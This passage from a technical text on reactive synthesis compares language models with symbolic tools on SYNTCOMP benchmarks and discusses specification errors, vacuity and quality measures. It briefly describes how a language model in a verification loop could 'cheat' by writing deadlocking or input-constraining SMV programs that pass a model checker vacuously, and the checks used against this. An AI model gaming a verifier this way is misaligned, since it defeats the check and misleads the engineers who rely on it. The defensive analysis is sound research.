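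### The counterexample-guided loop

The loop has four steps:

1. The proposer reads the specification φ and suggests a program M.
2. A model checker decides whether every trace of M satisfies φ.
3. If so, the loop ends and returns M.
4. If not, the model checker returns a trace that violates φ, and the proposer uses it to suggest another program.

For example, if the proposer suggests the arbiter that always favours client 1, the model checker returns a trace on which client 2 gets nothing. The proposer might then suggest the alternating arbiter, which passes.

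Proposers differ in how they use a counterexample. The tool that Castro and his co-authors tested on the dining philosophers turns each counterexample into a constraint that rules out other programs with the same fault. A language model receives the counterexample as text in its next prompt and can still make the same mistake.

The loop is sound, meaning that any program it returns satisfies φ, however unreliable the proposer is. This assumes that the model checker works correctly and receives the right input. If the proposer writes in a hardware language, for example, another tool has to translate the program for the model checker, and a bug in the translation could let a faulty program through.

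However, the loop may end without determining whether φ is realisable. If the proposer fails, φ may be unrealisable, but the proposer may also have missed a solution, or suggested a correct program that the model checker could not verify in time. By contrast, a game-based algorithm that finds no winning strategy has proved that none exists.

Letting the proposer suggest a counterstrategy, which the model checker can also verify, helps with the first possibility. Either a strategy or a counterstrategy always exists for a single controller that sees everything, but there may be neither for separate agents with different information. A designer who needs a definite answer about a single controller can run a complete synthesis algorithm alongside the loop and stop when either succeeds.

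Guessing also can't make synthesis easy for every specification, because some realisable specifications have only very large solutions, which no proposer can write down quickly. If every realisable specification had a circuit of polynomial size in the length of the formula, an algorithm could decide realisability in polynomial memory by checking all circuits up to that size one by one. No such algorithm exists, because realisability is 2EXPTIME-complete. The loop can be fast only when a small solution exists, although most of the specifications that engineers write may well have one.

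### One attempt by GPT-5

Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, tested language models on their own, without counterexamples. They used the 433 LTL specifications labelled as realisable in SYNTCOMP, an annual competition for synthesis tools. They compared the models with ltlsynt, a symbolic tool that uses the game-based method and solved the most benchmarks in the competition's LTL synthesis track in 2025. They ran it for up to ten minutes on each specification.

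OpenAI's GPT-5 had one attempt at each specification, with reasoning set to "medium" and a limit of 16,384 output tokens (words or parts of words). Its answer and the verification together could take up to ten minutes. Qwen2.5-Coder, a much smaller open model, could try repeatedly for ten minutes, but received the same prompt each time, with no information about earlier failures. Both models wrote solutions in SMV, a language that describes states and transitions, and in AIGER, which describes a circuit as a numbered list of gates.

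| Method | Solved, out of 433 | Mean time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| ltlsynt | 396 | 4.6 seconds |
| GPT-5, SMV | 229 | 107 seconds |
| GPT-5, AIGER | 150 | 124 seconds |
| Qwen, SMV | 50 | 165 seconds |
| Qwen, AIGER | 4 | 80 seconds |

The model checker found a violation of the specification in only 40 of GPT-5's 204 failures in SMV, and ran out of time in another 41. In the rest, GPT-5 either ran out of tokens (72 cases) or made syntax errors (51).

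The model checker also ran out of time on 42 of ltlsynt's solutions. Egolf and colleagues count these as solved because a theorem guarantees that ltlsynt's algorithm is correct, but they can't do the same for GPT-5's unverified answers. ltlsynt still leads by 354 to 229 if we count only verified solutions, and GPT-5 would reach only 270 even if all 41 of its unverified answers were correct. But a designer can ignore where a program came from only if the model checker finishes, because a language model's program has no other guarantee of correctness.

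The language models solved five specifications that ltlsynt didn't. Egolf and colleagues recommend running both kinds of tool in parallel, though on these benchmarks that raises the number of specifications solved only from 396 to 401.

### GPT-5.5 with counterexamples

*Natural Synthesis* reports the opposite ranking. It uses all 1,586 specifications from the competition's 2025 LTL track, with comments and names removed to avoid giving hints. The language model writes its program in Verilog, a standard language for hardware design. It names the program "solution" if it classifies the specification as realisable and "environment" if it classifies it as unrealisable, in which case the program should be a counterstrategy. A model checker has ten minutes to verify the program. If it finds a counterexample, the language model can try to repair the program up to twice.

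The check is easier because it can be divided up. If a specification requires several guarantees under certain assumptions, the model checker verifies each guarantee separately and reports to the language model which ones its program violates.

| Tool | First attempt | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |

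In the competition, ltlsynt solved 1,297 of the same specifications and the runner-up, SemML, solved 1,295, with an hour and 160 GB of memory for each. GPT-5.5 solved 170 more than ltlsynt. The counterexamples helped Google's Gemini more than they helped GPT-5.5, and Gemini solved more than ltlsynt only when it received them. Some specifications were counted as unsolved only because the model checker ran out of time, so the number of correct programs may be higher.

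The advantage is larger on difficult cases. Many of the specifications belong to families whose members differ only in a number, such as the number of clients. *Natural Synthesis* selects the largest version from each of 57 families. The symbolic tools each solved 19 of these, whereas GPT-5.5 solved 41 on average. Each additional client makes the game larger for a symbolic tool, but a language model can often write the same short Verilog program for 27 clients as for three, changing only the number.

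On its first attempt, GPT-5.5 solved 640 specifications as realisable and 752 as unrealisable. Comparing it with the symbolic tools on unrealisable specifications is unfair to GPT-5.5 in one respect, because the competition checks solutions only for realisable specifications. The symbolic tools can report that a specification is unrealisable without proving it, while GPT-5.5 has to produce a counterstrategy.

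But the check of a counterstrategy must also respect the order of moves. In most of these specifications the environment moves first at each step, so its program may use only the system's earlier outputs. Consider G (g ↔ r), which an arbiter can satisfy by copying each request. If the environment's program could read the current grant, it could request exactly when there is no grant, and would seem to defeat every arbiter. The prompt in *Natural Synthesis* asks for a program with the inputs and outputs swapped, but doesn't mention this restriction. The reported counterstrategies are therefore reliable only if another part of the process enforces the restriction. Comparing the 752 verdicts with those of ltlsynt would be a simple test, since any disagreement would mean one of the tools is wrong.

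### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Egolf and colleagues | *Natural Synthesis* |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 433, all realisable | 1,586, realisable and unrealisable |
| Best language model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
| Reasoning setting | medium | highest available |
| Output language | SMV or AIGER | Verilog |
| Attempts | one | up to three, with counterexamples |
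| Time limit for ltlsynt | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Solved by the language model | 229 (53%) | 1,467 (92%) |
| Solved by ltlsynt | 396 (91%) | 1,297 (82%) |

A workshop summary of *Natural Synthesis* gives four reasons for the different result: the paper includes unrealisable specifications, uses Verilog, provides counterexamples and allows more reasoning. The paper's figures suggest that the last two are not the main explanation. With medium reasoning and no counterexamples, GPT-5.5 solved 1,287 specifications, almost as many as ltlsynt. Counterexamples added only 75 specifications to its best first-attempt score.

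GPT-5.5 does need some reasoning, however. It solved only 123 specifications with reasoning switched off and 911 at the lowest setting, which used about 1,000 reasoning tokens on average. The highest setting used about 6,900 tokens and solved only 14 more specifications than the next highest.

This leaves the newer model, the output language, the limits on tokens and time, and the choice of specifications as possible reasons for the improvement. The output language matters, because GPT-5 solved 79 more specifications in SMV than in AIGER, where 145 of its answers had syntax errors. Neither study runs GPT-5 with Verilog and counterexamples, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the newer model.

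The results table in *Natural Synthesis* makes the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 look much larger than it is. It lists GPT-5 as having solved "229/1586" specifications, or 14 per cent, beside GPT-5.5's 1,467. But Egolf and colleagues gave GPT-5 only 433 of the specifications, so it solved 53 per cent of those it attempted. The paper does mention that the two experiments differ substantially.

The two studies are compatible. GPT-5 did worse than ltlsynt on realisable specifications with one attempt and limited reasoning, while GPT-5.5 did better on the full set with more reasoning and a model checker. Neither result shows that language models are better or worse at synthesis in general, and both would probably change with newer models, since GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026.

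Symbolic tools are also improving. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) report in *SemML 2.0* that their new version solves significantly more of the 2025 benchmarks than ltlsynt or the previous SemML, and solves them faster. SemML uses machine learning inside a game-based algorithm. Each state of its automaton is labelled with LTL formulas that describe what the rest of the trace must satisfy. A learned model uses these labels to predict which moves are likely to win, and the tool builds the most promising parts of the automaton first. It stops when the part it has built determines the winner. A bad prediction slows the tool down but can't produce a wrong answer. The tool can still prove that a specification is unrealisable, and the new version can also output the counterstrategy.

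All the comparisons above use the 2025 benchmarks, although the programme of the synthesis workshop SYNT (2026) lists a talk by Guillermo Pérez on the results of the 2026 competition. The comparisons also count only how many specifications a tool solves. According to *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (2024), the competition also ranks tools by the size of their solutions, measured in logic and memory elements. A language model that solves more specifications than ltlsynt could still produce larger circuits.

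### Completing distributed protocols

The symbolic tool has a smaller advantage when it also works by guessing. Egolf and colleagues also ran tests on completing distributed protocols written in TLA⁺, a language for describing concurrent systems. Each of the 171 tasks is a protocol with missing expressions, such as the condition under which a node may take an action. A grammar lists the expressions that may fill each gap. The number of nodes is fixed, so a model checker can verify the completed protocol.

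The symbolic tool, PolySemist, lists expressions from the grammar, checks each candidate protocol and uses the counterexamples to guide its search. It solved 140 tasks, compared with 136 for GPT-5 and 102 for Qwen. GPT-5 again had only one attempt at each task. PolySemist found the easier solutions faster than GPT-5, but the two were about equal with a ten-minute limit.

The language models completed 17 protocols that PolySemist couldn't, and PolySemist completed 16 that neither language model could. Running all three tools would solve 157 of the 171 tasks, so combining them is much more useful here than for the LTL specifications. When Egolf and colleagues removed the grammar and accepted any expression that made the protocol correct, GPT-5 solved 149 tasks and Qwen solved 133. PolySemist can't work without a grammar because it uses one to generate candidates.

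Qwen guessed without a memory of earlier attempts and often repeated itself. Only 7,326 of its 16,824 answers were different. On a task from another part of the study, which required a recursive function, all 516 of its proposals were one of two wrong programs. A search algorithm can keep a list of what it has tried. It can also show that a finite set of candidates contains no solution, whereas repeated failures by a language model may rule out only a few programs.

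### Strategies made of a few rules

A proposer has a better chance if the strategy it must find is short. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, use language models to find natural strategies, which are short by definition. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition on the current state and an action. The agent takes the action from the first rule whose condition is true. The last rule's condition, written ⊤, is always true, so the agent always has something to do. For example, robot 1 can keep the carriage out of position 1 with two rules:

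1. If pos2, push.
2. If ⊤, wait.

The complexity of a strategy is the total size of its conditions. If each symbol counts as one, this strategy has complexity 2. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k γ means that group A can enforce γ with natural strategies whose complexities add up to at most k. The formula ⟨⟨robot 1⟩⟩^≤2 G ¬pos1 is therefore true at position 0. With a limit of 1 it is false, because robot 1's strategy can then contain only the last rule. If robot 1 always waits, robot 2 can push the carriage to position 2 and then to 1. If robot 1 always pushes, the carriage moves straight to position 1 unless robot 2 pushes back.

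People can read such strategies, and agents with little memory can follow them, but there are a great many to search through. If s is the number of symbols (facts and logical operators) that the conditions can use, and a is the number of actions the agents have, there can be on the order of s^(k²) · a^k candidates. For s = 10 and k = 5, the first factor alone is 10^25. Checking one candidate is easy by comparison, because the model checker only has to remove the moves that the strategy doesn't use and examine what is left.

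Aruta and colleagues use Qwen3-32B, an open model, to propose strategies and a model checker called VITAMIN to verify them. If VITAMIN rejects a strategy, the language model receives an explanation and can try once more. VITAMIN also evaluates the ordinary ATL formula, which doesn't limit the strategy's complexity. This check can show that the group has no winning strategy of any size, and therefore no short one, which the loop of proposing and verifying could not establish alone.

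The language model achieved an accuracy of 92 per cent on 1,411 test cases. To understand this figure, one has to know how the study labels each outcome:

| Language model's final answer | Strategy of any size exists? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| no strategy | no | true negative |
| no strategy | yes | false negative |
| a strategy that VITAMIN rejects | yes or no | false positive |
| a strategy that VITAMIN accepts | yes | true positive |

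There were 41 false positives and 72 false negatives. VITAMIN rejected the strategies in all 41 false positives, so no user would have received one.

When a winning strategy exists but none is short enough, no answer can receive a correct label. In the carriage example with a limit of 1, the language model should answer that there is no strategy. But the ordinary ATL formula is true, so the algorithm returns the message "A strategy may exist; generate a valid JSON strategy." If the language model keeps its correct answer, the study counts a false negative. If it proposes a strategy instead, VITAMIN rejects the proposal and the study usually counts a false positive.

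Some of the 113 recorded errors may therefore be cases in which the language model was right. Aruta and colleagues lowered the limit in some of their examples to create such cases, but each one counts as an error, so the test set can contain at most 113 of them. An exhaustive search could identify them, at least where k is small.

Other choices make the result look better. The study leaves out 51 cases in which the language model reached its token limit and gave an incomplete answer. Counting these as failures would reduce the accuracy from 92 to about 89 per cent. The study also counts an answer as correct when the model proposes nothing and no strategy exists, so the 92 per cent is not the share of existing strategies that the model found.

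Aruta and colleagues also compare their tool with NatSTV, which searches exhaustively. NatSTV took about five minutes for a model with 12 states and ran out of time with 14. Their own tool took about 200 seconds for a model with 50 states, a group of 11 agents and a limit of k = 100. But an exhaustive search that finishes without finding a strategy proves that none exists within the limit, which two failed proposals can't prove. A higher limit also lengthens an exhaustive search but makes the language model's task easier, because more strategies become acceptable.

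### Designs for any number of agents

The loop depends on a model checker that can confirm a correct proposal. No such checker exists in general for parameterised synthesis, which asks for one design that works for every number of agents n, because verifying such a design is undecidable. Constructing one is also undecidable in general.

*Natural Synthesis* gives the example of a completion detector for n clients. Each client sends a signal when it finishes a task. The detector must report completion only after every client has finished at least once since the last report, and it must eventually report completion if all the clients finish. The language model's program has one bit of memory per client. It sets a client's bit when that client finishes, and when all the bits are set, it reports completion and clears them. The program uses n only as the number of bits.

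A model checker can verify this program for n = 3 or n = 27, but not for all n at once. *Natural Synthesis* therefore tests each program on individual values of n, up to the largest in the competition's benchmarks. If the program fails for any value, the counterexample proves that the design is wrong, and the language model can use it to repair the program. A program that passes every test may still fail for a larger n.

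Suppose an arbiter serves its clients in turn and stores the number of the current client in five bits. It works for up to 32 clients, but with more it never serves client 33. It would pass every test with up to 27 clients. Repeating the loop until a program passes doesn't remove this risk, because the loop accepts any program that passes the tests, even if it is incorrect for other values.

Each language model found a program that passed the tests for about 35 of 57 parameterised specifications on average. Counterexamples raised Gemini's average to 38 but made no difference for GPT-5.5. With n fixed at its largest value, the models solved almost the same number (38 for Gemini and 41 for GPT-5.5). *Natural Synthesis* concludes that finding a general design is only moderately harder for a language model than finding one for a particular n. This is plausible, since the programs often look much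 the same. However, the figures for general designs count programs that passed a finite number of tests, while those for fixed n count programs that a model checker has verified.

A person can sometimes supply the missing proof. In the completion detector, a client's bit is set exactly when that client has finished since the last report, so the detector reports completion exactly when all of them have. This argument holds for every n. For some systems, a theorem gives a cutoff, a number of agents for which a successful check implies that the design works for all larger numbers, so a model checker can verify the general design. Jacobs and Bloem's work on parameterised synthesis uses cutoffs for rings of processes that pass a single token around.

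Egolf and colleagues faced a similar problem with recursive functions, whose verification is also undecidable. They accepted a program if an automatic search found no counterexample. By this standard, GPT-5 and a symbolic tool called Cataclyst each solved 41 of 42 tasks, and Qwen solved 39. In earlier work on the same tasks, researchers had used a theorem prover to check every program Cataclyst produced, and all were correct. This is good evidence that the automatic search catches Cataclyst's mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the search catches language models' mistakes, which may be different, so confidence in a program that passes the search depends on which system wrote it.

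## When a system meets the specification but not the intention

A model checker's verdict is only as good as the specification it checks against. An error in the specification is harmful in verification, and more harmful when an algorithm also constructs the program from it.

Suppose an engineer means to write G (r1 → F g1) for the two-client arbiter but types G (r1 → F g2). If they have also programmed the arbiter by hand, it probably grants client 1's requests. The model checker then returns a counterexample in which client 1 makes a request and gets its grant. The engineer can see that this is the behaviour they wanted, so the formula must be wrong. A synthesis tool given the same formula may construct an arbiter that always grants client 2, which is now the smallest solution. This arbiter satisfies the specification, so a model checker would find no counterexample to reveal the mistake.

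A handwritten program is a second expression of what the engineer wanted, so a mismatch between the program and the specification can reveal an error in either. If the engineer forgets to specify a requirement, model checking can't detect the omission, but the program often meets the requirement anyway because the programmer has a sensible arbiter in mind. A synthesised program is derived from the specification alone, so it meets a forgotten requirement only by luck.

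The second expression is only partly independent of the first. If the same person writes both, one misunderstanding can cause errors in both, and a programmer who works from the formulas may copy any mistakes in them.

Synthesis reveals some errors by itself, because a specification that requires too much is often unrealisable. But if the specification requires too little, synthesis succeeds and the tool reports no problem.

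### An arbiter that never reads a request

The original formulas for the arbiter demand too little, since the two-state machine that alternates between the clients satisfies them without reading the requests at all. This may be acceptable on a bus, but not if each grant starts a motor. The obvious repair is to forbid grants without a current request:

G (g1 → r1) ∧ G (g2 → r2).

The specification is now unrealisable. Suppose both clients request at the first step and never again. The arbiter can grant only one of them at that step, say client 1. It must still grant client 2 eventually, but client 2 never makes another request, so the new formula rules out every later grant to it. Even an arbiter given all the requests in advance would fail, because no sequence of grants satisfies the specification for these requests.

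The engineer now has to decide what it means for a client to withdraw a request. If clients are supposed to keep asking until they get a grant, the engineer can add this as an assumption:

G ((r1 ∧ ¬g1) → X r1) ∧ G ((r2 ∧ ¬g2) → X r2).

Under this assumption, a machine with two states is enough. Its state records which client has priority. If only one client requests, the arbiter grants it at once. If both request, the arbiter grants the one with priority. After every grant, priority passes to the other client. A client that misses out at one step is still requesting at the next and now has priority, so neither client waits more than one step.

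If a one-step signal should count as a request that stands until the arbiter grants it, the prohibition was the mistake. The engineer should forbid only grants to clients with no outstanding request. That specification needs no assumption, but the arbiter has to keep track of outstanding requests. Both repairs exclude blind alternation, but they lead to different machines, and the original formulas don't determine which one the engineer wanted.

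Where the assumption appears in the formula also matters. If the specification is a single implication, saying that all the guarantees hold if both clients persist, then one withdrawal by client 2 means the arbiter no longer has to meet any guarantee. It may ignore client 1 from then on, or grant both clients at once. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, call such systems lazy. In their example, a flight control system must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If too many arrive, a system synthesised from the implication may stop serving all planes.

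For the arbiter, the engineer can prevent this by making mutual exclusion and the prohibition unconditional, and replacing the response property and assumption for client 1 with

G (r1 → F (g1 ∨ ¬r1)),

and likewise for client 2. A request now ends with a grant or a withdrawal, and a client that withdraws loses nothing except that request. The machine with the priority rule satisfies this specification too, so the stronger guarantees cost nothing here.

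Flight control is harder, because it may be impossible to serve 101 planes on time. Bloem and colleagues describe methods that aim to keep failures small when violations are small, for example by counting the steps at which a condition fails. Counting doesn't work for a condition such as "people eventually come", because it doesn't fail at any particular step.

### Winning by making an assumption fail

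In the arbiter example, only the clients can break the assumption. If the system can influence whether an assumption holds, it can satisfy the implication by making the assumption fail.

Suppose people bring parcels through a door, and a robot must deliver the parcels. Nobody can get past while the robot stands in the doorway. The engineer assumes that people pass infinitely often, since otherwise the robot would run out of parcels. Apart from the rules for how the robot moves and handles parcels, the specification is

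(G (door → X ¬pass) ∧ G F pass) → G F deliver,

where "door" means that the robot is in the doorway. The intended robot waits beside the door, takes each parcel to its destination and comes back. But a robot that moves into the doorway and stays there forever also satisfies the formula. From then on, either nobody passes, which makes G F pass false, or somebody passes in spite of the robot, which makes the first assumption false. The implication is true on every trace, although the robot may never deliver anything.

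Synthesis tools can return strategies that meet the specification but not the intention. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, tested the GR(1) tool slugs on a maze with three columns and two rows, where walls allow movement between the rows only in the middle column. A robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often, assuming that a second robot does the same for the other two. The robots are meant to give way to each other. In the strategy that slugs returned, if the second robot doesn't set off at once, the first parks in the middle column forever. If the second robot does set off, the first waits until the second has moved to the upper row, then occupies the lower left corner forever. Either way, the second robot can't keep visiting its corners, so the assumption fails and the specification is met even though the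 first robot doesn't complete its own task.

Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018) point out in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* that programs meant to finish can also win in this way, for a version of LTL with finite traces.

GR(1) synthesis commonly uses a stricter reading of the implication, which helps only in some cases. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with the specification

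(G F r ∧ G (r → X (¬r W g))) → G (r → X g),

where ¬r W g means that no request comes before the next grant, and none ever comes if there is no grant. The environment must request infinitely often but may not repeat a request before it gets a grant. A system that never grants anything leaves the environment unable to do both, so the implication is true. Under the stricter reading, the system must keep its step-by-step guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its step-by-step assumptions. The system that never grants anything now loses, because it breaks G (r → X g) one step after the first request, when the environment has not yet broken any rule.

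But if the guarantee is G (r → F g), the same system wins again, because it doesn't break this guarantee at any particular step. The stricter reading doesn't stop the robot in the doorway either, since G F deliver also has no deadline.

### Assumptions that the environment can enforce

One remedy is to accept an assumption only if the environment can enforce it whatever the system does. The same requirement applied earlier to the goals that an agent ascribes to its peers. The engineer can test an assumption by running synthesis with the roles swapped, so that the tool looks for an environment strategy that satisfies it. The assumption about the door fails because the robot can stand in the way.

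The engineer then has to state more carefully what they know about the people. They probably meant that people keep coming if the robot lets them through:

G F (door ∨ pass).

The environment can enforce this assumption together with the rule about the doorway by sending somebody through whenever the robot has left the doorway free. A robot that stands in the doorway forever now makes the assumption true, so it must deliver parcels infinitely often, which it can't do because none arrive. The intended robot still succeeds because it stays out of the doorway, so the assumption guarantees that people keep passing.

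The engineer has to test all the assumptions together. If G F pass were the only assumption, the environment could enforce it by sending people through regardless of the robot. The environment can also enforce the rule that nobody passes a robot in the doorway, but it can't enforce both at once.

A system can sometimes violate an assumption even when the environment can enforce it. Suppose the engineer assumes that either a caretaker unlocks a second entrance at the first step or people pass the door infinitely often. The environment can enforce this by having the caretaker unlock the entrance. But if the caretaker leaves it locked, the assumption holds only if people pass the door infinitely often, which the robot can prevent.

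In *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues define a condition that excludes such cases. An assumption is proper if some trace satisfies it and, after every history, either the environment can still enforce it or no continuation can satisfy it. The environment then never needs the system's help to satisfy the assumption, so the system can't make it fail. They also prove that two proper assumptions can combine into an improper one, as the two assumptions about the door do.

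For any LTL assumption, an algorithm can compute the largest part that meets this condition, called the core. The core of the caretaker assumption contains only traces on which the caretaker unlocks the entrance. The core of the original door assumption is empty, so the engineer knows that it can't describe the environment's behaviour. Testing whether an LTL assumption is proper takes doubly exponential time in its length.

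Bloem and colleagues note that enforceability is a demanding requirement. In the maze, it is reasonable to assume that the second robot will visit its corners, but it can't enforce this if another robot blocks it. Engineers would have to define when the second robot counts as blocked, and they could make new mistakes in that definition.

### Strategies that leave the environment a chance

Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumptions unchanged and restrict the strategies. They call a strategy non-conflicting if, after every finite history it can produce, the environment still has some continuation on which its assumptions hold. The robot that stays in the doorway violates this condition as soon as it gets there. Because the system's strategy must always leave the environment a way to meet its assumptions, the environment doesn't have to be able to enforce them.

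An engineer can't add this condition to the specification as an LTL formula. Suppose a robot stands in the doorway until somebody rings a bell, then steps aside and delivers the parcel. Its strategy is non-conflicting because people can always ring. If nobody ever rings, the robot produces the same trace as one that ignores the bell and never moves. An LTL formula is true or false of each trace separately, so it can't accept this trace from one robot and reject it from the other.

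The usual GR(1) algorithm must therefore change, because it doesn't distinguish between positions from which the system can make progress towards its goal and positions from which it can keep an assumption false forever. The new algorithm accepts a position from which the system can keep an assumption false only if a path to the goal also remains open. The number of symbolic steps grows with the square of the number of states, as it does for the usual algorithm.

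In tests on larger mazes, the new algorithm was about ten times slower and produced much larger strategies. Majumdar and colleagues also tested a version in which the second robot can jump over the first, so that blocking is impossible. The table gives the number of states in the strategies:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Blocking possible: usual algorithm | Blocking possible: new algorithm | Blocking impossible: usual algorithm | Blocking impossible: new algorithm |
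|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | 46 | 35 | 50 |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 5,799 | 3,926 | 6,000 |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | 14,259 | 4,938 | 15,465 |

All the strategies in the second column win by blocking the other robot. When blocking is impossible, the usual algorithm has to find a strategy that does the task, and on the 3 × 20 maze that strategy has 3,926 states instead of 64. By this comparison, doing the task accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the second and third columns on the first two mazes, but about a third on the 63 × 2 maze. The method's own overhead is clearer in the last two columns, where the new strategies have about one and a half to three times as many states.

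A non-conflicting strategy can still be far from what the engineer wanted. Suppose the robot stands in the doorway but moves aside for one time step in every thousand, and delivers a parcel whenever somebody gets through. The strategy is non-conflicting because people could pass infinitely often if they always came at the right moment. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness with a similar example, in which one robot leaves a route open for another. The second robot may have to go back to recharge its battery before it can use the route, and the first robot's strategy may prevent this.

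### Strategies that cooperate

A tool can also look for strategies that help the environment satisfy its assumptions. The most ambitious goal is to enforce both the assumptions and the guarantees, replacing A → G with A ∧ G. For the parcel robot this is unrealisable, since the robot can't make people come. According to Majumdar and colleagues, a 2015 method called cooperative reactive synthesis starts with this goal and, if necessary, relaxes it to accept a strategy that achieves the guarantees if the environment cooperates in the right way. This method handles a wider class of specifications than GR(1), but it doesn't exploit GR(1)'s efficiency as well as Majumdar and colleagues' own method does.

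If the environment consists of other components, the tool could construct programs for all of them. Bloem and colleagues explain the drawback with two components. Component 1 sends a signal infinitely often but never at two successive steps, and component 2 must repeat each signal one step later. If component 1's program signals every third step, component 2 can signal on a matching schedule without reading its input. Component 2 then fails if somebody replaces component 1's program with an equally correct one that signals every second step.

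Assume-guarantee synthesis, which Chatterjee and Henzinger introduced in 2007, excludes such solutions. The two programs must succeed together, and each must also work with any replacement for the other that meets its specification. Component 2 must then read the signal and repeat it.

The drawback is that some specifications no longer have a solution. Suppose component 2 must also never stay silent for two successive steps. Two programs can still achieve this together if component 1 signals at every second step. But component 1's specification also permits longer gaps between signals, and no program for component 2 could meet its own specification when those occur. The designers would have to tighten component 1's specification.

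For the parcel robot, restating the assumption is the best of these remedies because it is easy and corrects the engineer's mistake. In the maze, the second robot's goals are clear but the ways of blocking it are hard to list, so a non-conflicting strategy is more practical. Cooperation is most useful when the designers also control the other components. None of these remedies makes the system behave well after the environment breaks an assumption on its own. Bloem and colleagues compare eleven approaches and find that none guarantees correctness while also avoiding laziness, cooperating, and continuing to try in situations that a hostile environment could make hopeless.

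### Vacuous satisfaction

The alternating arbiter and the blocking robot each satisfy their specification in a way that makes part of the formula irrelevant. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and a model checker can test for it. The engineer replaces one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and checks the system again. If the system still satisfies the formula, that part made no difference.

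In G (r1 → F g1), replacing r1 with "true" gives G F g1, which requires infinitely many grants whether or not client 1 asks. The alternating arbiter satisfies this, so the requests made no difference to it. The arbiter with the priority rule doesn't, because it grants nothing when nobody asks. For the parcel robot, the engineer can replace G F deliver with "false". The implication then requires that the assumptions never hold together, and the robot that starts in the doorway and stays there satisfies it. Each check takes one extra run of the model checker and exposes a solution that satisfies the original formula.

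A positive result doesn't always indicate a mistake. A controller may satisfy "after every overflow, the system eventually resets" because its design makes overflows impossible, which is better than resetting. The test can also miss problems. The robot that steps aside once in a thousand steps passes the test for the parcel formula, because the assumptions can hold, and when they do, it has to deliver. The test requires only one trace on which the assumptions hold, whereas a non-conflicting strategy must leave such a trace possible after every history.

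A system with no infinite traces satisfies every LTL formula, because "all traces satisfy φ" is true when there are none. This matters when a tool checks programs written by a language model. In SMV, a program can contain constraints that leave some state without a successor, so execution gets stuck there. If every execution gets stuck, a model checker that considers only infinite traces will accept the program. Egolf and colleagues therefore ran the nuXmv model checker with an option that checks that every state has a successor. They describe this as a way to keep the language model from "cheating" by deadlocking.

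That check doesn't exclude every trivial solution of this kind. An SMV program could allow only steps at which no client makes a request. Every state would have a successor, and the response properties would hold because there would be no requests to answer. In their prompt, Egolf and colleagues tell the language model not to assign values to inputs and not to use the sections of a program in which it could state such constraints. A prompt can't guarantee that the model follows these instructions, so anyone who uses a similar loop should have a program check the answer against them.

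### Ranking the correct solutions

Vacuity tests can reject a bad solution but don't help choose among the rest. An arbiter with the priority rule and one that lets clients wait for a million steps can both satisfy the repaired specification. The engineer could add formulas until only the desired behaviour is left, but Bloem and colleagues warn that this is tedious and error-prone. They remark that if somebody has to specify the behaviour for every situation, it is better to implement the system directly.

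The alternative is to keep the specification short and give the tool a measure of quality. Bloem and colleagues suggest a penalty for each unnecessary grant, meaning a step at which gᵢ is on and rᵢ is off. The tool looks for a correct system with the lowest penalty. It has to combine the penalties within each trace, for example as a long-run average per step, and then combine the results across traces, for example by taking the worst case.

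With the original three formulas, this measure excludes the alternating arbiter, which makes an unnecessary grant at every step if nobody makes a request. But it also favours arbiters that delay some grants. Suppose both clients signal for one step and then fall silent. The arbiter can serve one of them at once, but its grant to the other will count as unnecessary unless that client signals again. The formulas require this grant but set no deadline for it, so the arbiter can postpone it. If it waits 100 steps before each such grant, it makes fewer of them per step than if it waits ten.

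No finite-state arbiter is optimal by this measure. Any finite-state arbiter has a limit on how long it postpones these grants, so the clients can repeat their signals and keep its average cost above zero. Another arbiter that waits longer can always bring the cost closer to zero. The engineer wanted to avoid pointless grants, but the measure also counts a late answer to a real request as pointless, so the tool can lower the cost by making clients wait.

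Adding a cost for waiting would correct this, but how the costs are combined can also hide an important difference. If requests persist, the longest wait is one step for both the alternating arbiter and the one with the priority rule. A worst-case measure therefore ranks them equally, although the arbiter with the priority rule always serves a lone client immediately. Bloem and colleagues doubt that a single number can express how desirable a system is. They suggest that it may be more natural to compare two systems directly and prefer one if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some.

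Quality measures are also useful when a system can't achieve all its goals. Camacho and colleagues give the example of a home robot that should cook dinner, wash the dishes and do the laundry before its battery runs out, with dinner the most important and the dishes next. Suppose its owner gives dinner 4 points, the dishes 3 and the laundry 2, and the battery can power either dinner alone or the other two tasks. The robot maximises its points by washing the dishes and doing the laundry, which earns 5. The owner's points rank the tasks correctly, but they make the two lesser tasks together worth more than dinner.

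If the tool treats the specification as a fixed requirement and uses the measure only to choose among correct systems, the chosen system will satisfy the specification even if the measure is a bad one. But a bad measure can still lead to a worse system than an arbitrary choice would, because the tool searches for the system that scores highest, whether or not it does what the designer intended.

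## From intentions to formulas

Most of the repairs to the arbiter and the parcel robot consisted of writing a better formula. That works only if the engineer can read and write temporal logic correctly, and even people who know LTL well make mistakes in it.

### How well people read and write LTL

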